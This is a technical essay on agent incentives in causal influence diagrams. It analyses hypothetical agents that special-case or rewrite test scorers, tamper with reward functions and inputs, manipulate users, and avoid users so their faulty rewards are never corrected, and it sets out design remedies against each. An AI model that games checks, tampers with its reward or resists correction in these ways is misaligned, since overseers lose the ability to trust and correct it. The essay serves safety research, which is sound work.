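Under *counterfactual fairness*, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, a decision is unfair if changing a person's sensitive attribute, such as race, would change the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive.

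The university could remove the incentive by withholding the high school from the predictor, though this would make its predictions somewhat less accurate. Race would then become more useful to the predictor. When the predictor has the high school as an input, adding race doesn't improve its predictions. Without the high school, race gives some information about which school an applicant attended, so an optimal predictor that gained access to race would use it.

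### A candidate definition of gaming

A designer wants the agent to respond to the program, but an agent that games its score often also responds to how the score is computed. This suggests that an agent has an incentive to game if some feature of the evaluator has a response incentive under the implemented reward (the rule that computes its score) but not under the intended utility. Everitt and colleagues do not propose this definition.

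The coding agent example tests whether response incentives can identify gaming. Suppose the agent cannot change the scorer's code and can only idle, work honestly or special-case the tests. A grader G is strict or lax, with probability 0.5 each, and the agent sees which before it acts. The strict grader uses hidden tests, so special-casing passes only if G is lax. Honest work passes whenever the program works, which happens with probability 0.8 under either grader. The diagram has an information link from G to the agent's decision D and an arrow from G to P (whether the tests pass).

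| Policy | Expected reward | Chance that the program works |
|---|---|---|
| Always work | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always special-case | 0.5 | 0 |
| Work if G is strict, special-case if G is lax | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The best policy depends on the grader and earns 0.9. If the agent could not see G, its best policy would be to work every time, which earns 0.8. G is therefore material. It also has a response incentive, because the only optimal policy responds to G. Seeing the grader raises the agent's reward by 0.1 and halves the number of working programs the designer gets.

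Now suppose the utility were T (the program works) instead of the reward. The path from G through D to T is blocked because D is known. The other paths from G pass through P, a collider that the agent does not observe, so they are also blocked. G is therefore d-separated from the utility given D, and the agent can ignore G. Both conditions of the candidate definition are met, so the definition correctly classifies the agent as gaming.

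G can have a response incentive even if the agent sees only a clue about the grader, such as the name of a configuration file. Suppose the clue indicates the right kind of grader with probability q. After a clue that the grader is lax, special-casing passes with probability q, while working passes with probability 0.8. If q is above 0.8, every optimal policy special-cases on that clue, so G has a response incentive. If q is 0.8 or lower, always working is optimal and G has no response incentive, although the diagram still admits one.

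### Gaming that never varies

The candidate definition fails when the agent cheats all the time. If every grader is lax, special-casing is always best, so the program never works and an optimal policy can ignore G. G then has no response incentive, and the agent does not count as gaming, even though it is worse for the designer than the agent that cheated half the time. If one grader in a thousand were strict and the agent could see which, every optimal policy would have to respond to G, and the same agent would count as gaming.

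Hiding the grader removes the information link, so G cannot have a response incentive in any model, but the agent can still game the task. When half of the graders are strict, hiding them stops the gaming because the agent does best by working. If 90 percent are lax, special-casing earns 0.9 against 0.8 for honest work, so the agent cheats every time without knowing which grader it has. The boat in CoastRunners is a real case of gaming without such knowledge, since the scoring never varied and the boat did not need to observe it.

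A defender of the definition could ask how the agent *would* respond to a different evaluator, but whether an agent counts as gaming would then depend on which alternatives the analyst thought of. If we add an occasional strict grader to the model, the agent that always cheats has to respond to it. But an honest agent would also respond to some imagined evaluators. Suppose the reward is exactly T, and we add an evaluator that sometimes rewards idling instead. Every optimal policy under that reward would idle when it saw this evaluator, and no optimal policy under the intended utility would, so the honest agent would count as gaming. To use this test, someone would first have to decide which alternative evaluators were fair.

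### Harmless responses

The candidate definition also flags agents that do nothing wrong. Suppose half of the graders accept only programs indented with tabs and half only programs indented with spaces, the designer doesn't care which, and special-casing never passes. An agent that can see the grader's preference works honestly, matches the indentation and earns 0.8. An agent that cannot see it picks an indentation at random and earns 0.4. The preference has a response incentive under the implemented reward, but the agent could ignore it if the utility were T. The candidate definition therefore counts matching the indentation as gaming, even though the program works as often as the designer could hope.

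The designer could add indentation to the intended utility, but would have to do the same for every harmless convention of every grader.

Counterfactual fairness faces a similar objection. Carey and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that predicts car accidents partly from a person's address. Race influences where people live, so the system has a response incentive on race. Critics argue that this may be acceptable, since address is reasonable to use in estimating accident risk. One remedy is to count only influence along unfair paths. Carey and colleagues left a path-specific response incentive to future work, and Carey reports that Ashurst and colleagues have since established a criterion for the single-decision case.

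A path-specific version would not help with the graders, because the preference for tabs and the laxness of the tests reach the agent through the same information link. The two cases differ in what the agent then does to the program. But that is downstream of the decision, and a response incentive concerns only what is upstream.

### When the designer also wants a response

The second condition, that the feature has no response incentive under the intended utility, can also make the candidate definition miss real gaming. Suppose a company assigns strict graders to payment software and lax ones to throwaway scripts. It wants slow, careful work on the payment software and quick but honest work on the scripts. The intended utility depends on the kind of software, which the grader indicates, so an agent that did exactly what the company wanted would respond to the grader, G. An agent maximising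 the implemented reward also responds to G, but by special-casing the scripts. G has a response incentive under both utilities, so the definition does not count the cheating as gaming.

Gaming here depends on how the agent responds. Carey makes the same point about incentive concepts generally, writing that many aspects of behaviour may depend on the precise response of one variable to another and not just on whether there is an effect. Comparing the two policies decision by decision would expose the special-cased scripts. But that would amount to checking whether the policy that is best for the reward is bad for the intended utility, and the definition would no longer use response incentives.

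### Obeying a request to shut down

In safety, designers often want a response incentive, because someone who asks a system to stop wants the request to change what it does. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) studies this with a chatbot that first chooses whether to manipulate its user, then receives a request to continue or stop, and then chooses what to do. Continuing is worth 1 or −1 to the user, with equal probability, and stopping is worth 0. The chatbot cannot see which value applies. A user who has not been manipulated asks it to stop exactly when continuing would be bad for them, and a manipulated user asks for the opposite.

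If the chatbot's reward is the length of the conversation, the request gives no information about the reward once the chatbot's choice is fixed, so the request is non-requisite and has no response incentive. The chatbot maximizes its reward by always talking, which is worth 0 to the user on average. If the chatbot's utility is instead the user's own, and it has not manipulated the user, the only optimal policy is to do as the user asks, which is worth 0.5. The request then has a response incentive, which the designer should want.

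A response is still not the same thing as obedience. Carey and Everitt define a policy as *obedient* if

P(the system shuts down | do(the user requests shutdown)) = 1.

The intervention matters because it covers requests that the user would not normally make. A chatbot that manipulated its users into never asking it to stop would never disobey an actual request, but it might ignore one if it came. A response incentive does not rule this out, because if requests to stop never occur in the model, optimal policies can do anything when they receive one.

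A chatbot can also respond to a request without obeying it. If it manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, it stops exactly when the conversation is bad, and the user again gets 0.5 on average. This chatbot responds to the request as much as the obedient one does. A system that always shuts down is obedient by this definition, even though it doesn't respond to anything.

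Obedience alone does not protect the user. A chatbot that manipulates the user and then obeys will continue only the bad conversations, for an average utility of −0.5. Carey and Everitt add two conditions. The user must be *vigilant*, meaning that they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, they expect to be worse off if the system continues. The system must also be *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down would not leave the user with negative expected utility. Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since even a vigilant user would then have no reason to stop it. Obedience, vigilance and caution together guarantee that the user's expected utility is not negative. Vigilance depends partly on what the system does to the user before the request, so guaranteeing it requires examining how the system influences the request as well as how it responds.

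## Reward tampering as a control incentive on the reward function

Reward tampering happens downstream of a decision, when the agent's actions affect the process that computes its reward. A control incentive therefore seems better suited to defining it than a response incentive, which concerns what lies upstream. The simplest proposal is that an agent tampers if it has a control incentive on its own reward function. Testing this proposal requires a model in which the reward function can change, and Everitt and colleagues built one for their paper on reward tampering (revised 2021).

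### A reward function that can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*. At each time step t, the world is in a state S_t and the agent takes an action A_t. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. A fixed function gives each state a reward, and the agent can change the state but not the function.

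Everitt and colleagues add variables for the function itself. Θ_t (theta) holds the settings of the implemented reward function at time t, and Θ* holds the settings that the designer intended. The same formula R then gives two rewards for each state:

- the observed reward R(S_t; Θ_t), which the agent receives
- the intended reward R(S_t; Θ*), which would encourage the task the designer had in mind

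A standard agent maximises the expected sum of observed rewards. The reward function's settings at the next step, Θ_{t+1}, follow the distribution P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, Θ*, S_t, A_t). They depend on the current settings, Θ_t, because a change to the function lasts until something changes it again. They depend on the state, S_t, and the action, A_t, because the agent may edit the function or do something that leads a user to edit it. They also depend on the intended settings, Θ*, because users who correct the function are aiming for those settings.

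*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) deals with agents that modify their own harness, the program that runs a language model and gives it tools. Later versions of the agent inherit the modified code, so damage to the evaluation can build up from one round to the next.

In the diagram of this process, the agent's first action can affect later rewards in two ways. The agent can change the world, along A_1 → S_2 → R_2, or change which outcomes the reward function rewards, along A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2. Θ_2 also influences Θ_3, so one change to the function can affect every later reward. Everitt and colleagues would like the agent to earn its reward through the states, because users mostly care about the state of the world and rarely about the reward function's settings for their own sake.

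### Rocks and diamonds

Their example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended task is to gather diamonds and leave the rocks. The observed reward at time t is

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area).

The reward function is initially wrong because it rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The grid has a tile for each of the function's settings, and the agent flips a setting between −1 and +1 by standing on its tile. When the agent visits the user, the user corrects the function by setting diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1.

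Suppose for simplicity that there is one rock and one diamond. The table gives the reward at each time step once everything is in place.

| Plan | Rock setting | Diamond setting | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user, collect the rock | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Visit the user, collect the diamond | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, flip the diamond setting, collect both | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |

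Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal standard agent changes the settings so that both are +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. In the simplified grid, this plan doubles the observed reward, but the user gets nothing because the rock cancels out the diamond.

The agent takes many steps, but we can treat its whole plan as one decision, as with the coding agent, and check for a control incentive. Suppose the agent still collects both objects, but the settings are what they would have been if it had visited the user. The diamond then earns 1 and the rock loses 1. The observed reward falls from 2 to 0, so there is a control incentive on the reward function.

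### When tampering pays

In Claim 1 of their paper, Everitt and colleagues state the general result that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function". They define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. They write "may" because a path in a diagram permits an incentive but does not guarantee one.

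They give one exception, which is that the agent has nothing to gain by changing the implemented function if it already assigns the maximum reward to every state. There are others, such as when every edit available to the agent would lower its reward.

Other researchers have described conditions under which tampering is certain to increase an agent's reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proof about an agent with an action called REWIRE, which fixes every future reward at a constant. The proof assumes that this constant is higher than any legitimate reward, so rewiring earns more than any course of action without tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) derives similar conditions for agents whose reward depends on observations rather than the true state of the world. These agents gain by manipulating a measurement,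 without changing the reward function. Everitt and colleagues treat such input tampering as a separate problem with its own remedies.

These proofs are straightforward once we assume that the agent can rewire its reward function and that doing so yields more reward than performing the intended task. For a real system, an engineer would need to establish both facts.

### Tampering as a broken condition

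Claim 1 is about a motive for tampering, so it needs a separate definition of tampering. Everitt and colleagues use the term *intended-RF conditions*, where RF stands for reward function, for conditions that a user assumes will hold, perhaps without saying so. The user hopes that if these conditions hold, the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

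Typical conditions are that the agent does not alter the reward function's source code or interfere with the feedback that trains it. "Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" gives a partially real example, in which a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could perhaps use the bug to set its own score. In a hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write an update that replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward.

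In the grid, the conditions forbid the agent from walking around the user and from visiting the settings tiles. The plan that earns 2 breaks both conditions. Formally, the conditions are a set of permitted state-action pairs, so they can be checked one step at a time.

This definition does not require an incentive. An agent that changed the reward function by wandering onto a settings tile at random would have tampered, even if the change lowered its reward. An agent that never found out how to change the function would not have tampered, however much it stood to gain. The causal influence diagram helps to predict whether a capable agent will tamper, while the conditions in the definition determine whether a given change counts as tampering.

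Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify reward function tampering in a standard Markov decision process, because doing so depends on interpreting part of the environment as the implemented reward function. A video game could use the same grid, with the tiles included by the designer as bonuses for players to find. Standing on a tile would make diamonds worth points, and a good player would do it as early as possible. The states, actions and rewards could be identical to those in the original example, but nobody would call the player's behaviour tampering.

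Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) found the same difficulty when the reward comes from a person whose preferences can change (*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*). In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. If the system's objective scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him conspiracy theories is optimal whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps.

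Most people would call this manipulation. But Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can also describe a situation in which the influence seems desirable. They conclude that the formal structure alone may not identify the right notion of optimal behaviour. The conditions in the tampering paper supply some of the missing information, but someone has to choose them. If a user did not think to rule out flattery, an agent that used flattery to get better feedback would not be tampering under that user's conditions.

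### The coding agent that can rewrite its scorer

Defining reward tampering as a control incentive on the reward function would avoid the need for conditions. This definition works well for the invented coding agent when all four of its options are open, which makes rewriting the scorer for a reward of 2 its only optimal policy.

The table applies the usual test, giving one variable at a time the value it would have had under another decision.

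| Variable | Value when the agent rewrites the scorer | Value under an alternative decision | Reward with the alternative value | Control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: scorer rewritten | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| P: tests pass | 0 | 1 (special-case the tests) | 2 | No |
| T: program works | 0 | 1 with probability 0.8 (work) | 2 | No |

If the scorer were intact, the agent would get 0 instead of 2, because it has written no program and has not touched the tests. If the tests passed or the program worked, the reward would still be 2, because the rewritten scorer always gives 2. The incentive is therefore on S alone. One way to describe the problem with reward tampering is that once the agent can rewrite the scorer, it no longer gains anything through the program or the tests.

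Whether a control incentive counts as reward tampering depends on which nodes the analyst labels as the reward process. If the agent could not rewrite the scorer, it would special-case the tests and have a control incentive on the test results, P. An analyst who counted P as part of the reward process would have to call this tampering too.

### Incentives without tampering

There can be a control incentive on the reward function even when the agent does not tamper with it. Suppose the coding agent can idle, work honestly or damage the scorer so badly that it always gives a reward of 0. Working is optimal, with an expected reward of 0.8. If the scorer were in the state that damaging it would produce, the agent would get 0. Since 0 differs from 0.8, there is a control incentive on the scorer, although the agent only has reason to avoid breaking it.

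A safety measure could cause the same problem. Carey points out that if designers penalise an agent for its impact on a variable, the agent acquires a control incentive on that variable, because it gains by keeping the variable steady. If a designer penalised a coding agent for every change to the scorer, the agent would have a control incentive on the scorer, and the proposal would count it as tampering for protecting the scorer as instructed.

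An agent that changes its reward function and gains from the change is not necessarily tampering, because the designer may want the change. Two versions of the rocks-and-diamonds grid with different contents illustrate this. In both, a wall now blocks the settings tiles, so the agent can change the function only through the user.

| | Two diamonds, one rock | One diamond, two rocks |
|---|---|---|
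| Observed reward from avoiding the user and collecting rocks | 1 | 2 |
| Observed reward from visiting the user and collecting diamonds | 2 | 1 |
| Optimal plan | Visit the user | Avoid the user |
| Observed reward if the settings were those of the other plan | −2 | −2 |
| Control incentive on the reward function? | Yes | Yes |
| Broken condition | None | Walked around the user |

In the grid with more diamonds, the agent has a faulty reward function, goes to the person who can repair it, and then does the intended task, as a designer would hope. It has a control incentive on the reward function because it benefits from the repair. In the grid with more rocks, the agent walks around the user to keep the faulty function, and Everitt and colleagues count preventing an update as a form of reward tampering. The two incentives are equally strong if we measure strength by the gap between 2 and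 −2, so a threshold on strength would not separate the two agents either.

Even with the conditions added to the diagram, a control incentive does not distinguish an agent that gains by breaking a condition from one that gains by keeping it. Let B be 1 if the agent breaks a condition by walking around the user, and 0 otherwise, with arrows from the decision to B and from B to the settings. In the grid with more rocks, B is 1. If it were 0, the user would have corrected the reward function, and the agent's two rocks would earn −2 instead of 2, so B has a control incentive. In the grid with more diamonds, B is 0. If it were 1, the reward function would still be faulty, and the agent's two diamonds would earn −2 instead of 2, so B has a control incentive here too. The analyst can tell the two agents apart by the value of B, but that is just checking whether the agent broke a condition.

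Another way to repair the proposal is to count an agent as tampering only if it has a control incentive on the function and leaves it different from the intended one. This classifies both grids correctly, but it requires knowing Θ*, and in most real cases designers use an imperfect reward function because they can't write down the one they intended. The result is also debatable when an agent corrects its own function without permission. If the settings tiles were accessible, an agent could turn the faulty function into exactly the intended one by standing on each tile once. This repair would not count that as tampering, but the definition based on conditions would, since the agent was not supposed to visit the tiles. Someone who cares only about the outcome might accept the agent's correction, but not someone who wants users to keep authority over the reward function.

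Similar cases arise outside the grid. An agent that improves its own harness has a control incentive on the harness if the improvements raise its score, but it is meant to make those improvements. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers may not want to avoid all influence on people's preferences, because beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

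### Tampering without incentives

The proposal also misses cases in which an agent damages its reward function but gains nothing from the damage. Suppose a coding agent can write a program with the software library already installed, which succeeds with probability 0.8, or upgrade the library first, which raises the probability to 0.9. The upgrade also disables the scorer's test for security flaws. The agent's programs never have such flaws, so they would pass the test anyway.

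The only optimal policy is to upgrade, which damages the scorer. If one of the designer's conditions is that the agent leaves the scorer's code intact, the agent has tampered. But the agent would get the same expected reward of 0.9 if the check were still working, so there is no control incentive on the scorer. The diagram allows such an incentive, but this model does not have one. The damage matters to whoever uses the scorer next, perhaps on a program that does have a flaw.

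Everitt and colleagues leave side effects to future work, along with several other questions. Carey covers them with the impact incentive. To apply it, an analyst chooses a variable W, a baseline policy π′ for comparison, a distance measure δ and a threshold c greater than 0. W has an impact incentive if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(W_π, W_π′)] > c,

where W_π and W_π′ are the values W takes under the two policies when chance events are the same. Utility determines which policies are optimal and plays no other part, so it makes no difference whether influencing W helped the agent. In the library example, let the baseline be to work without upgrading, and let the distance be 1 if the scorer's code differs and 0 if it does not. The average distance is 1, so the scorer has an impact incentive for any threshold below 1.

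The diagram test is less strict than the one for control incentives:

**A diagram with one decision D admits an impact incentive on W if and only if W and at least one utility node are both downstream of D.**

A diagram admits an impact incentive on W exactly when both W and a utility node are downstream of the decision. W does not have to be on a path to the utility node. If W is not downstream of the decision, no policy can change it, so the distance is always 0. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has distance 0 from itself. In either case there is no impact incentive. For the other direction, Carey builds a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and both W and the utility copy it. The optimal policy chooses 1 and the baseline chooses 0, so their values of W always differ. Any diagram that admits a control incentive on a variable also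 admits an impact incentive on it, since a path from the decision through the variable to a utility node puts both downstream of the decision.

An agent can tamper without having a control incentive or a response incentive, because a tie between optimal policies can remove both. If special-casing the tests and rewriting the scorer both earned a reward of 2, an agent that happened to rewrite the scorer would still be tampering.

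Trained agents are often not optimal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments on two tasks in which agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, could relieve their own simulated needs and so raise their own reward signal. In both tasks, the agents relieved their needs and ended their episodes without solving the task. An analysis of optimal policies would have predicted the opposite, because solving the task was optimal at every setting the researchers checked. The experiments are small, but they show that an agent can exploit its reward signal even when a better policy is available.

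### Choosing a baseline

If tampering were defined as an impact incentive on the reward function, what counted as tampering would depend heavily on the baseline. A natural choice is inaction, which Carroll and colleagues use to define influence on a person's reward function. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for reward influence if every optimal policy makes the reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. They note that this is broader than earlier definitions based on causal influence diagrams. It defines influence rather than tampering, and they accept that some influence is good.

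Testing for tampering by comparing the outcome with inaction gives the wrong result in both of the walled-off grids. An agent that stands still never meets the user, so the function stays faulty. In the grid with more diamonds, the agent gets the function repaired, which counts as an impact, so the test would classify this honest agent as tampering. In the grid with more rocks, the agent avoids the user and the function stays as it would have been under inaction, so there is no impact and the test would not classify this evasive agent as tampering.

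Using a policy of walking straight to the user as the baseline gives the right answer in both grids. The agent that seeks the repair ends up with the same reward function as the baseline, and the agent that avoids the user does not. The baseline also gives the right answer in the original grid, where it ends with rocks at −1 and the optimal agent ends with them at +1. It works because it already satisfies the intended-RF conditions, so choosing it requires knowing those conditions. Even then, it would give the wrong answer about an agent that pointed out a mistake in the user's own correction, because the resulting reward function would differ from the baseline's although the agent had broken no condition.

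## Changing the objective to remove the incentive to tamper

A control incentive on the reward function is a poor definition of tampering, but the diagram test can still help a designer remove the motive to tamper. Deleting the path from the agent's actions through the reward function to utility rules out the incentive, whatever the functions in the model are. Designers often cannot remove the link from the agent's actions to the reward function, because a capable agent may find a way around isolation or encryption. But they choose the objective, so they can remove the link from the reward function's settings to utility instead.

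### Scoring the future with today's reward function

A standard agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), so whatever settings are in force at time t decide what the state at time t is worth. Jürgen Schmidhuber met the resulting problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. His solution was to let the program judge simulated futures by the function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimisation*. At step k the agent maximises

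Σ_{t>k} R(S_t; Θ_k),

with the settings of step k throughout. Those settings already have their value when the agent chooses, so it cannot influence them, and no later settings appear in the sum.

In the simplified grid with one rock and one diamond, the faulty function gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The standard agent earned 2 by flipping the diamond setting and collecting both objects. If plans are scored by the current settings, that plan is worth 1 − 1 = 0, while collecting only the rock is worth 1, so the agent no longer gains by flipping a setting.

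If a user corrects the reward function halfway through, the agent may push rocks into the goal area and then take them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour time-inconsistent. They distinguish two agent designs, one that takes its own future change of goal into account when planning and one that doesn't.

A *TI-considering* agent (TI for time-inconsistency) accounts for how changes to its reward function will affect its later actions. Its objective still has a path through the reward function, A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3. The settings at step 2 determine the agent's action at that step, which changes the state at step 3, and the step-1 function scores that state. In the grid, visiting the user would lead the agent to collect the diamond later, which scores −1 under its current function, while staying away and collecting the rock scores 1. The agent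 therefore avoids the user and the settings tiles and gathers rocks. It never rewrites its reward function, but it prevents the function from being corrected, which also counts as tampering.

Their Claim 2 is that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. The claim requires three assumptions, each corresponding to missing arrows in the diagram.

- **Private.** The settings do not affect the state directly, only through what the agent does.
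- **Uninformative.** The settings carry no information about how the state will change.
- **State-based.** The reward for a time step depends on the state at that step and not on the settings at that step.

These assumptions can fail in practice. If other agents can read the reward function, an agent may gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the settings are informative, a TI-considering agent may gain by modifying them to learn something from the user's reaction.

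A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would control all its later actions and keep pursuing the current reward function. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used this idea in 2016 to design agents that people can safely interrupt. In the diagram of this objective, no arrow runs from the reward function's later settings to the later actions, so no path leads from those settings to the reward. According to Claim 3, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function if the function is private and state-based. The claim does not require the function to be uninformative, because the agent plans as if it would never observe the later settings.

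In the published grid, the user stands directly below the starting tile and a wall blocks the way to the right. The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to walk around the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. This success depends partly on the layout, because the agent gains nothing by having its reward function repaired. In the grid with two diamonds and one rock, the standard agent went to the user because the repair raised its reward from 1 to 2. If the user stood off the direct route, a TI-ignoring agent would collect the rock and never visit the user. Deleting the path removes the incentive to seek corrections along with the incentive to tamper.

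Everitt and colleagues leave designers to choose between a TI-considering agent, which protects its reward function from accidents, and a TI-ignoring agent, which lets users change it.

### Learning a goal without influencing it

Neither design accounts for the possibility that its current reward function is wrong. An alternative is to let the agent anticipate corrections but not influence them. Armstrong and his co-authors call a reward-learning process *uninfluenceable* if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does.

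One such design is *direct learning*, in which the agent's utility is R(S_t; Θ*), the reward under the intended settings Θ*. Nobody can write these settings down, so the agent treats them as a hidden variable, starts with a probability distribution over them and updates it on data D_t that the user provides. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goal from what the person does. The agent's actions cannot affect Θ*, so no causal path from its actions to its utility runs through Θ*.

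The path A_1 → D_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3 runs through the data, so the test cannot rule out a control incentive on the data, and Everitt and colleagues need a further argument. Every path from the data to a reward passes through the agent's later actions, so the data can raise the reward only by helping the agent choose those actions. Claim 4 is that, if the data are private and uninformative about state changes and the rewards do not depend on them directly, the agent's only instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. In the grid, an agent that knows the user's corrections are trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the grid also contained an unreliable source, the agent would not change its estimate of the reward function because of that source.

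An agent with an incentive to get information can be unpleasant for the person who has that information. For example, Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Another difficulty is that the agent never observes Θ* or the rewards that depend on it, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's data relate to them. The designer has to specify that relation, for instance by assuming that people mostly choose actions that serve their goals, but this assumption does not hold for a user the agent has manipulated. If the specified relation is wrong, the agent may judge a genuine correction to be uninformative and ignore it.

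The other design uses a *counterfactual reward function*. The agent's rewards depend on the states it actually brings about and on the settings its reward function would have had if the agent had followed a fixed policy, π_safe. Like the definition of a control incentive, this combines the effects of two courses of action in one utility. Changing the real settings does not change the hypothetical ones, so the agent cannot earn more by editing its reward function. Claim 5 is that, under the original three assumptions, the agent's only remaining instrumental goal for the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one.

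Suppose that in the grid π_safe goes to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the reward function would then reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. The designer does not have to specify how reliable the data are, but the agent must be able to learn how the user makes corrections, and the user must make them the same way in the real and hypothetical cases. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under π_safe, such as one prompted by damage that the agent's own behaviour caused. Someone also has to choose π_safe, just as someone has to choose the baseline for an impact incentive.

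Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches in an agent that plans for corrections through an uninfluenceable learning process but is TI-ignoring about changes to that process. If the learning went wrong, users could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

### Tampering with the reward function's inputs

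An untouched reward function can still give the wrong reward if its information is false. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as changing the relationship between the task-relevant features of the world and the reward function's observations beyond its intended range of variation. Turning a camera stays within that range, but holding a picture in front of the lens does not. The definition refers to task-relevant features rather than the whole state of the world because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, even when that is a picture.

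They also call input tampering a type of gaming, in which false inputs make the reward function give the wrong reward. This blurs the border between gaming and tampering, even though their definition of reward tampering excludes gaming.

In their second grid, the agent and the reward function both see only the four tiles above and to the right of the agent. By standing on a special tile, the agent adds a fake diamond to this view. The most rewarding plan is to cover all four tiles with fake diamonds and then go to the goal area. The tampering follows the path A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2, where Θ^O holds the settings of the observation process. According to Claim 6, a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with these observations. An agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs the information itself. Giving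 the two separate observations removes that reason.

The first remedy is to base the reward on everything the agent has done and observed. Claim 7 is that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering. The proof uses a function that rewards the agent only for following that policy. In the grid, it would reward one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. Everitt and colleagues point out that anyone who could write this function could program the policy directly. History-based rewards also cannot prevent tampering with the function itself, because a function that has been replaced can no longer penalize the agent.

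The second remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs. An agent that plans ahead keeps an internal summary, B_t, of what it has seen and uses it to predict what it will see next. If the agent has taped a picture to its lens and can remove it, it must keep track of where the diamonds really are to predict well. A reward function that takes B_t as input could then ignore the picture.

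Beliefs raise the time-inconsistency (TI) problem again. One predictive model might represent 90 percent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the predictive model changed from the first to the second, a fixed reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. Claim 8 is that a TI-considering agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. Claim 9 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model if the reward function is fixed and the predictive model is private.

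This does not guarantee that the agent does the task. The reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can game it by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Observations must also sometimes reveal progress on the task, because otherwise the agent's beliefs need not track that progress.

### Scoring a recommender by unchanged opinions

The same approach works for variables other than the reward process. *Agent Incentives* proposes scoring the post recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The influenced opinions then have no path to utility, so the diagram no longer admits a control incentive on them.

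Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this redesign. They divide the world into ordinary variables and a *delicate* part, Z, for which a good reward is hard to specify and which is easy to manipulate. Political views are one example, because it may be unethical to rank them at all. The market price of an asset is another, since deliberately influencing it may be illegal. A *path-specific objective* counts the effects of an action on utility except those that pass through Z. Up to a constant, the agent maximises the expected value of

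U_{a, Z_ā},

the utility if it takes action a while Z has the value it would have had under a default action ā. With the paths from the action to Z gone, the objective admits no control incentive on Z.

The two invented models of the recommender show the effect of this change. Let Z be the user's mood and let the default be a calm post. In the anger model, only the mood affects clicks, so both posts score 0.3 when the mood is held calm, and the recommender gains nothing by making people angry. In the content model, only the post affects clicks, so inflammatory posts still score 0.6. The recommender shows them, and the user still ends up angry. Even in the anger model, the tie gives the recommender no reason to avoid the inflammatory post.

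Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require Z to be *stable*, meaning that influence the agent has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. A variable can be stable but still manipulable, like a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives careless handling. They think stability is plausible for an isolated reward function, and perhaps for political views, which already withstand pressure from many sides. They know of no way to prove it in general, and they note that several earlier methods relied on it without acknowledging it.

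A path-specific objective can also be described as removing *intent*. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, whether or not its policy is optimal, a directed path must run from its decision through that outcome to a utility node. Under a path-specific objective, the recommender may still make people angry, but it cannot intend to in this sense.

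### Indifference and impact penalties

Designers could instead use an *impact penalty*, which reduces the reward when the agent changes a protected variable. Suppose the recommender loses 0.4 whenever a user ends up angry. In both invented models, inflammatory posts are then worth 0.2 and calm posts 0.3, so the recommender chooses calm ones. The penalty works in the content model, where the path-specific objective failed.

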